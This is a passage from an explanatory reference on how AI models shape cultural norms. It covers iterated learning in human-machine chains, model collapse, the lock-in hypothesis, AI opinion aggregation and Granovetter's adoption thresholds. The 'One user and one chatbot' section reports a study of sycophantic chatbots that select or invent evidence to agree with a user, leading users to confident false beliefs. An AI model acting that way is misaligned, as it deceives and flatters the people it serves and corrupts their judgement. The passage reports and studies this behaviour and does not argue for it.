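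Weak preferences can also produce a very strong custom. Suppose that half the notes contain neither opening and so give no information. A learner who samples then chooses according to its prior, and a prior of 0.6 for A still leads to a share of 60%. A learner who picks the most likely option chooses A every time it reads such a note. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, A then ends at 92% for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9. The custom in such a chain shows which option the learners prefer but very little about how strongly.

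People may not fit either description exactly. Griffiths and Kalish defend sampling by pointing to many experiments in which people's choices match the probabilities of the outcomes. People can also keep several variants in use. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, discusses a model of this by Florencia Reali and Griffiths. A learner hears both variants, estimates how often the previous speaker uses each, and adopts the average of its beliefs as its own rate of use. If all rates seem equally likely beforehand, a learner who hears A in 8 cases out of 10 will use it 75% of the time. The learner gives a weight of one sixth to an even split and five sixths to what it heard, as in the copying model from the beginning of this reference, but with the prior in place of the AI. Blythe shows that in the long run this amounts to random copying with a constant pull, whose strength depends on the prior.

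### A chain of people and machines

Griffiths and Kalish's proof requires all learners to have the same prior, but their formula for two variants also gives the result for a mixture of priors. Suppose that people have no preference between the two openings (a prior of 0.5) and that AI models favour A (a prior of 0.9). All learners sample from their beliefs, 10% of notes are misleading, and each link in the chain is equally likely to be a person or an AI model.

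A learner can adopt A after a learner who held B, or B after one who held A. A's long-run share is the probability of the first change divided by the sum of the two probabilities.

| Links in the chain | Adopts A after a learner who held B | Adopts B after a learner who held A | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| Machines only | 55% | 6% | 90% |
| Half people, half machines | 36% | 12% | 75% |

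The mixed chain ends above 70%, the simple average of the two priors, because machines pass on less of what they read than people do, and more of their own preference. A person adopts A 82% of the time after a learner who held A and 18% of the time after one who held B, a difference of 64 percentage points. For a machine the difference is only 39 points, since it usually adopts A either way. The result is still an average of the two priors, but the machines' prior has a weight of 63% although machines make up only half the links.

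The learner with the stronger preference has more influence, whether or not that preference is right. If people had the strong preference and machines had none, people would have more influence by the same amount. A machine's preference matters most for norms about which people have no firm expectations, which are also the norms they are most likely to ask for advice about.

The people in this chain end up using A 66% of the time, although none of them favours it, and the machines use it 84% of the time. A's overall share is 75%, or 77% if people and machines strictly alternate. It falls to 56% if only one link in ten is a machine.

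### Whether people keep what a machine adds

A stays more common in the mixed chain only if machines keep joining it. If a single machine enters a long chain of people who have no preference, the machine holds A 74% of the time, but its influence fades, and the next three people hold A only 66%, 60% and 56% of the time.

Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, observed much the same with real people. Their 177 participants looked for profitable eight-move routes through small networks in which each move gained or lost points. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even when the loss leads to bigger gains. Each participant watched the previous player's route and score before choosing a route. The researchers ran two chains of eight players on each of 800 networks. One chain was all human, and in the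 other the second player was an algorithm. They tuned the algorithm to give little weight to large losses, unlike people, but to play about as well as a person overall.

In networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, people who came directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they otherwise would have. The next players gained about 13 points, which could have been chance, and the players after them gained nothing. Participants did not know whether they were watching a person or an algorithm, so distrust of machines cannot explain why the benefit faded. They copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from people whose routes scored equally well. In the all-human chains, too, players copied less from routes with large losses. People's preference for avoiding losses thus removed the algorithm's contribution within a few links. In simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues,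 a benefit could last if algorithms kept appearing throughout the chain.

A later experiment from the same research group, discussed earlier as an example of persistence without lock-in, had a different result. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (*Nature Communications*, 2026) involved 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. The best strategy was to accept three small losses to reach the largest rewards. Only one of the 600 participants in the all-human populations discovered it. In the mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in 9 of the 15 at least one player in every later generation still used it. In the other six it disappeared before the end.

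Several differences between the two experiments could explain why the strategy survived. In the later one, participants saw the average scores of five earlier players and chose which one to learn from, and 87% chose the highest scorer. They then repeated that player's moves before trying for themselves. They also learned a general rule that worked on new networks, whereas participants in the earlier experiment had watched a single route. Between 30% and 50% of participants in the later generations of the mixed populations could describe the rule in writing. Since these features all changed together, the comparison doesn't show which one mattered most.

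The experiment's proposed conditions for a machine's discovery to last are that people seldom find it alone, can learn it and pass it on, and can easily see its advantage. Pilot versions failed when the strategy was so simple that people found it on their own, or so long that they could not repeat it.

The third condition is the hardest to meet for norms. Players could see who scored highest, and learning from that player countered their own reluctance to accept losses, but nobody can see a score for a condolence note. With a pure convention, no option is better than the others, so choosing whom to learn from by results cannot preserve a machine's contribution, and people's own preferences can gradually erode it. An AI system would then have to keep repeating its suggestion, as widely used chatbots do.

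### Learning from a machine that learned from people

The machines in these experiments had their own preferences or strategies. An AI model trained on people's behaviour can instead exaggerate patterns in that behaviour, like the majority-reporting model in the previous section.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested a three-link chain from people to an image-recognition network to new people. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They trained the network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. A new group then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their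 own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block and 61% in the last. Because people gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, they had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

The network's bias toward "sad" came from the way it handled unreliable data. It was almost unbiased when the researchers trained it on correct labels. When they changed 3% of the correct labels to "sad", its bias was also 3%. When they gave it random labels of which 53% were "sad", it called every set sad. If the pictures do not help to predict the label, the more common label is always the most likely answer. The same mechanism turned a prior of 0.6 into a share of 92%, and here the small majority in the data acts as the prior.

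A chain of people did not amplify the bias. People who had seen the first group's answers called 55% of new sets sad, which was not a significant change. Those who then learned from them did not call significantly more sets sad than they had at the start. Glickman and Sharot also switched the labels to test whether the bias failed to grow because people gave different answers or because participants trusted people less.

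| Source of the answers, and what participants were told | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | "More sad" answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI, described as AI | 33% | 61% |
| AI, described as a person | 17% | 55% |
| People, described as AI | 32% | 55% |
| People, described as people | 11% | No significant increase |

Both the answers and the label contributed. People changed their minds about as often when they saw human answers they believed came from an AI as when they saw real AI answers. A model of a mixed chain therefore needs one number for how biased the machine's output is and another for how much weight people give it.

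That weight can also make people more accurate. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, whereas one that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. The two effects were equally strong relative to where people started, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. People who do not notice a biased algorithm's influence would be slow to correct for it.

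Glickman and Sharot also tested a belief closer to social norms. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants more often picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, while a control group that saw abstract patterns did not.

Larger models can exaggerate people's biases too. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o and other LLMs relied more heavily than people on facial appearance when judging competence. The difference remained when the models rated faces on a nine-point scale instead of choosing between two. In these tests, however, the models were instructed to follow their instincts when uncertain, which may have enlarged the effect.

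The face experiment covers only one cycle. Nobody trained a second network on the judgements of the people who had reached 61%, so the experiment does not show how far the bias would go if the cycle continued, or if one AI model learned from everyone and advised everyone. The judgements also had right answers, unlike most questions about norms. People who practised alone lost their initial bias after the first block.

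### Machines that learn only from machines

In the extreme case, a chain has no people after the start. Such chains can end in model collapse, the loss of variety mentioned earlier. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treated this process as iterated learning and asked which features of language disappear and in what order.

The experiment used two 7-billion-parameter LLMs, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model learned from 50,000 passages of text and then wrote 50,000 new ones for the next generation. Every generation started from the same original model, and only the text passed down the chain. This matches the theorem's assumption that all learners begin with the same prior.

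The main measure was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. For example, two sentences about someone giving something to someone usually share a pattern. Human-written text scored 0.43. LLaMA-2's score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Mistral's score also rose and then fell.

Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to pressure to simplify. A model that learns from limited text picks up regular patterns most easily, so the language at first becomes more systematic. But nothing in the chain rewards informative text, and the simplification continues until useful distinctions disappear. To check whether the rise came instead from removing irregularities in the original text, they started another chain from artificial text that was already as regular as they could make it. Its score rose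 from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. This rise is small, so it supports their explanation less strongly than the fall does. The two chains started at different levels but ended at nearly the same one, as expected if they were converging to a shared prior.

Filtering the text by usefulness prevented the fall. In one version, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements fitted together, and whether its meaning survived a summary. Only the best 70% went on to the next generation, and compositionality was still 0.48 at the end. When the researchers kept a random 70% instead, it fell to 0.33, about the same as with no filter, so the benefit came from which passages the filter selected. The filter had roughly the same effect on language as visible scores had on the machines' strategy in the human experiment. Both helped preserve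 something that learners' own preferences would have removed.

Rare forms disappeared first. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rare irregular verbs became regular. For example, "wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived. Constructions whose use depends on the situation, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7. The experiment did not test customs, but a custom that few people follow could be similarly vulnerable if it survives mainly in text that machines write for one another.

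These models are small by current standards, and no new human text entered the chain after the start. Guo and colleagues also cite research in which keeping the older data alongside the new prevented collapse. Their result is therefore a limiting case that real systems approach only if people stop contributing and nobody checks what the machines pass on.

### Whether LLMs sample from their beliefs

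The mixed-chain example assumed that machines are Bayesian learners that sample from their beliefs. LLMs produce text by random sampling, one word or part of a word at a time, but this doesn't mean their judgements vary in proportion to their beliefs.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, relied on the sampling assumption to measure what GPT-4 expects. They used its answers to generate new prompts, without changing the model. In one task, they told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked how many heads to expect in the next 100. They then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted chance of heads, told the model the result, and repeated the question. After twelve rounds, most of the 100 chains were close to all heads or all tails. By the theorem, this would mean that GPT-4 expects a coin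 to land almost always heads or almost always tails. People had produced the same pattern in an earlier experiment.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no such expectation could produce the same result. Suppose it repeats the proportion it was given, predicting 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10. The next ten simulated flips may then contain 2 heads or 5, and the count varies randomly from round to round. Once the count reaches 0 or 10, it can never change. This is random copying in a population of ten, where one variant eventually replaces the other by chance. Cui and Yu call the resulting pattern a "false prior" because it comes from the procedure and not from the model's beliefs.

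They proposed telling two kinds of learner apart by starting chains from different points. A learner that samples ends up with the same distribution each time, whereas one that repeats proportions ends at all heads in 30% of chains that start with 3 heads and 70% of those that start with 7. In the coin task, GPT-4o-mini behaved like a learner that repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B behaved like samplers, ending with the same distribution from every start, and the two Claude models centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o always ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads. In a second task, where the models guessed a man's lifespan from his current age, all of them behaved like samplers. The same model can therefore follow different answering rules in different tasks. The results cover only two tasks and models from 2024, so they do not show how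 a current LLM would answer a question about manners.

The objection undermines the exact figure, but a model's preferences still have an influence. Guo and colleagues describe the link between LLMs and Bayesian learners as a structural similarity, not a mathematical identity, and they cite work in which non-Bayesian learners also amplify their biases along a chain. The figure changes if the machines in the mixed chain always pick the most likely option. With a prior slightly below 0.9, they adopt whatever they read, and A's share is 50% instead of 75%. With a prior slightly above 0.9, they adopt A whatever they read, and its share is 87%. Two AI models with almost identical preferences could therefore lead people to quite different customs, and asking each model which opening it prefers would not reveal the difference.

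## One AI model that learns from everyone and advises everyone

In the chains of the previous section, each learner passes something on and then drops out. A chatbot with many users keeps learning from and answering all of them, so people can hear their own opinions again, mixed with everyone else's. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop eventually leads a population to hold false beliefs with great confidence. They support the argument with a theorem, a simulation in which LLMs stand in for people, and an analysis of real chatbot conversations. The theorem identifies a real mechanism, but whether it applies to a large population depends on how much weight the AI model gives each user. The simulation and the conversation analysis are much weaker evidence.

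### How an opinion comes back as evidence

Suppose people want to know what percentage of bereaved people would mind receiving an AI-written condolence note. There is a true percentage, and each person occasionally sees a reaction that gives a rough indication of it.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, every user has two beliefs about such a quantity. The private belief rests only on the user's own observations. The aggregate belief also includes what the user has heard from the AI model, and the AI model can learn only from this second belief. Each belief consists of a best guess and a precision, which measures how much evidence the guess seems to rest on. To combine two beliefs, an agent averages the guesses, weighted by their precision, and adds the precisions.

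That procedure is correct for independent sources, but a chatbot that learns from its users is not independent of them. For example, a user might tell it that about 60% of people would mind. It pools this opinion with everyone else's and later reports a figure near 60%, which the user takes as confirmation from an outside source. But the figure partly reflects the user's own opinion, which is now counted twice. The user becomes more confident, the AI model learns from the more confident opinion, and its next answer sounds even more confident. Qiu and colleagues think developers and users both make this mistake in practice, since developers treat users' feedback as unaffected by the model, and users see the model as an objective third party.

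Trust determines how much weight an agent gives this confidence. An agent with a trust of 0.1 in another counts a tenth of the other's stated precision. With a trust of 1 it counts all of it, and with a trust above 1 it gives the other's belief more weight than an equally confident belief of its own. The trust matrix lists how much each agent trusts every other. With one AI model and N − 1 users who never talk to each other, the nonzero entries take only two values, λ1 for the model's trust in each user and λ2 for each user's trust in the model.

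### When the loop locks in an error

One trip around the loop multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2, because N − 1 opinions are weighted by λ1 when they enter the model and by λ2 when they come back. Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone's aggregate belief reaches the truth if this product is at most 1. If it is greater than 1, the probability of reaching the truth is zero, and beliefs settle on some other value with ever-growing confidence. Their general theorem covers any pattern of trust, including one with no AI in it. The threshold is still 1, but it applies to the spectral radius of the trust matrix, which is the factor by which a signal passing through the network eventually grows at each step.

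With 100 users and both trusts at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly on the boundary. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has no observations of its own, and that in each round every user makes one new observation and opinions go once around the loop. After the first round, the model counts each of the 100 users' observations at a tenth, so its opinion carries the weight of 10 observations. In the second round, each user counts a tenth of that, which is 1, and adds the two observations they have now made themselves, for a total of 3. The totals in the next three rounds are 6, 10 and 15.

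| (N − 1)λ1λ2 | Trust on each side | Observations a user seems to have after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 41 | 910 | 1,910 |
| 1.0 | 0.100 | 55 | 5,050 | 20,100 |
| 1.1 | 0.105 | 75 | 1.5 million | 21 billion |
| Observations all 100 users have really made | | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Early on, users are less confident than the pooled evidence would justify, because they and the model discount each other heavily. On the boundary, they become overconfident after about 200 rounds, but new observations still carry enough weight to bring their guess to the truth. Simulations by Qiu and colleagues also showed convergence with overconfidence at exactly this point. Just above the boundary, confidence grows exponentially and new observations soon stop mattering. At a product of 1.1, the first eight rounds supply more than half of the final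 belief's weight, and all the rounds after the fiftieth together supply less than 1%.

The theorem shows that the final belief differs from the truth, but doesn't give the size of the error. If the users' errors are independent, they largely cancel out even in the early rounds. In the example with a product of 1.1, where a single observation is typically off by 10 percentage points, the population's final belief is about 0.2 points from the truth, which few people would call a false belief.

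The error is much larger when users start with the same misconception, which averaging over many users cannot remove. Suppose the true figure is 50%, but everyone initially believes 60%, as firmly as if they had made ten observations. At a product of 1.1, they settle on 55% and stay there, however much evidence they collect afterwards. At 1.0 or below, the misconception gradually disappears.

### How trust changes with the number of users

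Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 users both trust values need only exceed 0.1. With a million users, the threshold falls to 0.001. But this assumes that the model's trust in each user stays the same as the number of users grows, so that its confidence grows in proportion to that number.

The result changes if the model divides a fixed amount of trust among its users. This is this reference's own inference from the formula. If λ1 = 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out and the product is λ2. Lock-in then requires λ2 to exceed 1, which means people must give the model's belief more weight than an equally confident belief of their own. With λ2 = 0.1, the product is 0.1 whether there are a hundred users or a million. In an intermediate case, where the model's trust in each user is one over the square root of the number of users, 100 users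 reach the boundary at λ2 = 0.1 and 10,000 users at λ2 = 0.01.

Whether a large population locks in therefore depends mainly on how trust changes as the population grows. In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people lower their trust as a group grows, and suggest that a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. The model's trust in its users depends instead on how developers train it. An LLM that learns to reproduce the mix of opinions in its data would report the same mix whether it came from a hundred people or a million, which resembles divided trust. A model whose confidence in an answer rose with every additional user who agreed would be closer to the original assumption. The theorem leaves both trusts as free parameters, so it doesn't determine which description fits a real chatbot.

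In an extension, Qiu and colleagues let each user have a different pair of trusts that change slowly over time. Lock-in follows if the products of these pairs add up to more than some constant above 1, so a small group can matter more than a large one. For example, 1,000 occasional users with a product of 0.0001 each add only 0.1 to the sum, while a dozen heavy users with a product of 0.1 each add 1.2. If those dozen people rely heavily on the model and also supply much of its training data, they can lock in a belief for everybody.

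### Averaging opinions without adding up confidence

In a model published a year later, people divide a fixed amount of trust among their sources. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. It adds an AI model that averages everyone's opinions and becomes one more source for everyone. The weights sum to one and beliefs carry no measure of confidence, so nothing can grow without limit. The population always reaches a consensus, and the researchers study how far it lies from the average of what people knew at the start.

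The consensus can differ from the average of everyone's initial opinions because people listen mostly to their own group. Suppose that two thirds of the population belong to a majority and that links within a group are four times as likely as links between groups. Without AI, the majority's initial opinions have 75% of the influence on the consensus instead of 67%, because majority members often hear one another's views. Now suppose that everyone gives the AI model a weight of 20% and that the model moves halfway toward current opinions at each step. By the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues, the majority's influence falls to 71% if the training data represent the two groups in proportion, but rises to 81% if the majority gets 90% of the training weight. With groups of these sizes, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight makes the consensus worse than it would be without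 AI, at any level of segregation.

Their main theorem concerns developers who do not know how segregated the population is or how much each group uses the AI. If the model updates faster than some threshold, almost no choice of training weights improves the consensus in all the situations they consider, but with slower updates, a range of choices does. In the example with proportional training data, the majority's influence falls further, to 69%, if the model moves only a tenth of the way toward current opinions at each step. A slow model preserves more of the original, independent opinions, whereas a fast one keeps learning from opinions it has already shaped.

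Slow updating looked harmful in the simulations based on Rogers' paradox, where a rarely updated AI model passed on outdated answers. This is compatible with the result from Acemoglu and colleagues, since in their model all the evidence arrives at the start and the truth never changes. A developer whose users ask about a changing norm faces both problems, because frequent updates train the AI on data it has already influenced and infrequent updates leave its answers out of date.

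Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one global model with several local ones. When each group has first-hand knowledge of a different topic, separate models that learn each topic from the group that knows it always improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global model worsens learning about at least one topic. The guaranteed improvement from separate models depends on developers knowing which group is well informed, and on each group relying on the model for its own topic more than the other group does. The first condition is often plausible for norms, because members of a community usually know its customs best.

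### One user and one chatbot

The feedback remains even when each person has a tailored model. Qiu and colleagues argue that tailoring replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user per model, the condition for lock-in becomes λ1λ2 > 1, so at least one of the two must trust the other more than itself. If both trust values are 0.1, their product is far below 1, but a personal assistant may give its only user's views a lot of weight.

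*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this smaller loop within a conversation. In each of 100 rounds, the user expresses an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. Some fraction of the time the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it chooses evidence that supports the opinion just expressed, inventing it if necessary. The user updates correctly by Bayes' rule but assumes that the chatbot picks its evidence impartially.

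Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that invented evidence at random did less damage, so the harm came partly from the agreement itself.

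Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot limited to true statements could still mislead by choosing which truths to mention. Users who knew that chatbots may be sycophantic went wrong much less often, though they recognised a very sycophantic chatbot more easily than a mildly sycophantic one. When the researchers combined the two remedies, users still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot if 20% or more of the replies were sycophantic. Informed users found it harder to detect sycophancy when the chatbot selected truths than when it made things up.

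This loop affects a population differently from the shared one. Some simulated users became certain of the truth and others of the opposite, depending largely on chance events early in the conversation. If everyone had such a chatbot, each person's belief could lock in while the population remained divided, so measuring only diversity would not detect the lock-in.

### A simulation with LLMs in place of people

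The theorem represents a belief as a number, but people discuss norms in words, so Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small LLM, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. The agents' initial opinions also came from Reddit. In each round, an agent consulted the authority, which had access to the group's beliefs, and updated its belief according to an assigned level of trust.

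Another LLM scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started in two camps and averaged about 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. Eight runs with different topics and starting opinions gave similar results.

The instructions probably contributed to this outcome. Each agent was told that the authority had expertise, and had to state its own belief in fewer than ten words and take an unambiguous stance without calling the issue complex. This gave agents with moderate opinions some reason to abandon them. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs, and in the published excerpts it received the agent's own opinion and five from the group. Repeated selection from a small sample can eliminate beliefs by chance alone, as random copying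 does. To attribute the convergence to the feedback loop, researchers would need to compare these runs with otherwise identical ones in which the authority never learns from the agents.

The simulation also does not test the theorem's threshold. Its agents receive no new evidence, and its topics have no agreed true answer, so it cannot show whether evidence would have corrected the agents' beliefs. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues say they want future simulations to include new evidence.

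Because LLMs play the people, the result is stronger evidence about LLMs than about people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compares six LLMs with 391 UK participants who changed or kept their views after reading Reddit comments. The LLMs had to predict each participant's opinions from a description of that person. None could reproduce the participants' initial opinions, or update as the participants did when starting from opinions it had generated itself. Adding demographic and personality details did not consistently help. Qiu and colleagues avoid the first problem by starting from real Reddit opinions, but after one round their agents are updating from opinions that an LLM wrote.

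The speed and extent of convergence are especially doubtful. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that LLMs often reproduced the direction in which people's beliefs moved, but some models exaggerated the size of the change. Repetition also matters in a feedback loop. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that whether repeating a statement sways a simulated social media user depends on which LLM plays the user, and that the surrounding posts affected the ratings about as strongly as the statement itself. A simulation with one small LLM can show that the loop can produce convergence in language, but not how strongly or quickly people would converge.

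### The evidence from WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real behaviour using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to GPT models. Their version contained 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. They hypothesised that the variety of ideas in users' messages would fall over time, and that the trend would turn downward whenever a new version of GPT, trained on newer human data, replaced the old one.

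They used LLMs to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree of increasingly general groups. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is based on the size of the smallest group that contains both concepts in a random pair. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if the only group each pair shares is the whole tree, 0.5 if the smallest group each pair shares has 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

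The formula gives a lot of weight to close matches, so copied text could lower the score sharply. If 99% of pairs were unrelated and 1% were identical, the score would fall from 1 to 0.33. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that shared their opening with more than 75 others. Most of the removed conversations came from people using the site to run software.

To test the second hypothesis, they used a regression kink design. This method fits one curve to the data before a known date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. Most other influences on what people discuss change gradually, so an abrupt change in slope on the day of a model update suggests that the update caused it.

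| Question | Main measure (lineage diversity of value-laden concepts) | All six combinations of measure and data |
|---|---|---|
| Did diversity fall over time with GPT-4? | Yes | Generally yes |
| Did it fall over time with GPT-3.5? | No, it rose | Mixed |
| Did the trend turn down at GPT-3.5's June 2023 version? | Yes | Yes |
| At GPT-3.5's January 2024 version? | Yes | Significant in two, and upward in one |
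| At GPT-4's January 2024 version? | Yes | Yes |
| Did individual heavy users' diversity fall after updates? | Not significantly (p = 0.07) | Downward in all, significant in two |

The rise among GPT-3.5 users contradicts the first hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues considered whether users had moved demanding tasks from one model to the other, but doubted this could explain such different trends for moral and political concepts. They suggest that people may also discover more uses for a chatbot over time, which would increase variety.

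The results at the updates are more consistent but harder to interpret. A bend shows that users' messages changed around the time the model did, but the model's training on people's beliefs may not be the cause, because a new version may also differ in ability, style or what it refuses to discuss. The measure also records only which subjects people raise, so someone who asks about abortion every week could reverse their opinion without changing the score.

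A bend could also arise because different people started using the site. The analysis of individual users addresses this by comparing each person with themselves. It covered the most active 1% of users, with data from 181 to 272 people depending on the measure. Four of its six results, including the one for the main measure, were not statistically significant. The claim that updates make the same people's ideas less varied matters most to the lock-in hypothesis, but it therefore has the weakest evidence.

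Later research adds to this concern. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months and compared them with users in a larger version of WildChat. Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits, while the population as a whole changed about three times as much, mostly because new users differed from earlier ones. The study also found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and a lot of automated traffic. The dataset identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so several people may appear as one user, or one person as several. These findings are hard to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' description of the data as free of self-selection bias.

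Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and write that they do not know why the drops occurred. They are firmer in their summary for a general audience on the conference's page, where they report noticeable and sustained drops in variety immediately after new versions and do not mention the rise among GPT-3.5 users. They propose randomised experiments to get stronger evidence. An AI company could vary what its chatbot learns from or tells different users, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

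An experiment would have to cover the whole loop, from people to the model and back to people. A year after the lock-in paper, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno still described the closed loop as unstudied in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026). They add that the usual remedies for model collapse, such as keeping older human text in the training data, do not help if AI has already shifted people's opinions, because new text written entirely by people will reflect the shift. In their view, convergence is not inevitable and depends on factors such as how similar the available models are, how varied people's questions are, and how often people act on the answers.

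### From beliefs to norms

The theorem applies to questions that have a true answer and on which people keep receiving independent evidence. Like Rogers' paradox, it therefore does not apply to a pure convention such as British spelling, where there is no error to lock in.

People can be confidently wrong about how many others send AI-written condolences and how many disapprove. If most people start out overestimating the disapproval, a chatbot that learns from them can repeat the overestimate back to them and seem to confirm it. This shared misconception, known as pluralistic ignorance, could then persist even though everyone sometimes sees evidence against it.

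Lock-in is more serious for attitudes than for a fixed fact, because attitudes change. In the example with a product of 1.1, suppose disapproval is 50% for the first 50 rounds and then rises to 60% for good. The population's estimate never rises by even 0.1 of a percentage point, because almost all of its weight rests on the early rounds. At a product of 1 or less, the estimate would eventually reach 60%. Real people might notice that everything they now see contradicts the accepted figure, but the users in the model keep trusting the chatbot as before.

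The theorem also assumes that beliefs do not affect the thing they are about, but beliefs about norms often do. Suppose 40% of people mind AI-written condolences, but everyone becomes convinced that 70% do. Some of those who do not mind will stop sending them, and some may criticise others for sending them, in order to fit in. People will then observe behaviour that supports the mistaken 70% estimate, and the estimate will become true if people come to share the disapproval they express.

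## Adoption thresholds and the speed of change

People differ in how readily they follow others. One person sends an AI-written condolence note once a single acquaintance has done so, while another waits until nearly everyone has. Most of the models so far gave everybody the same rule, so in the coordination game everyone switched at 40%. When people differ, their average readiness no longer determines the outcome, and a few AI agents that switch early can spread a norm through a population where it would otherwise have stalled. How often this happens depends on how early AI agents switch, and recent measurements of that differ widely between AI models and situations.

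### Granovetter's crowd

An adoption threshold is the share of others who must have adopted a behaviour before an individual adopts it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter took the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation and turned it into a general model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Joining becomes safer as the riot grows, and each person joins when the benefits begin to outweigh the risks. One person has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have joined.

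Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The instigator still breaks the window, but nobody will join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends there, even though the other 99 people are the same as before. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

The same arithmetic applies to AI-written notes. The stalled crowd contains two people with threshold 2. If one of them is replaced by an AI agent with a threshold of 1, perhaps an assistant that writes on its owner's behalf, the change again reaches everyone. The instigator sets off the agent, and the two of them set off the remaining person with threshold 2. The agent could replace anyone except the instigator with the same result. If it replaced the instigator, nobody would start, because an agent with a threshold of 1 can pass a change on but can't begin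 one, unlike an agent that uses the new variant whatever others do.

Low thresholds also speed up adoption. In Granovetter's original crowd, one person joins per round, so full adoption takes 100 rounds. If AI agents with a threshold of 1 replace every fifth person (those with thresholds 4, 9, 14 and so on), there are 22 adopters after two rounds, 52 after four and all 100 after 14, which is about seven times faster.

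For any set of thresholds, the rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share who have adopted by round t and F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. Adoption stops at the first share for which F(r) = r. Granovetter applied the rule to thresholds that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 25%. As the standard deviation grows, the final number of adopters in 100 rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100, because the few people with very low thresholds are now just numerous enough to set off the rest.

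A small share of AI agents can also tip a population into near-universal adoption. When thresholds have a standard deviation of 11, adoption stops at 1.7% without AI agents. If AI agents with a threshold of 1% replace a random 1% of the population, adoption stops at 3.5%, but if they replace 3%, it reaches almost everyone. This takes 13 rounds, and adoption is still only 11% after eight.

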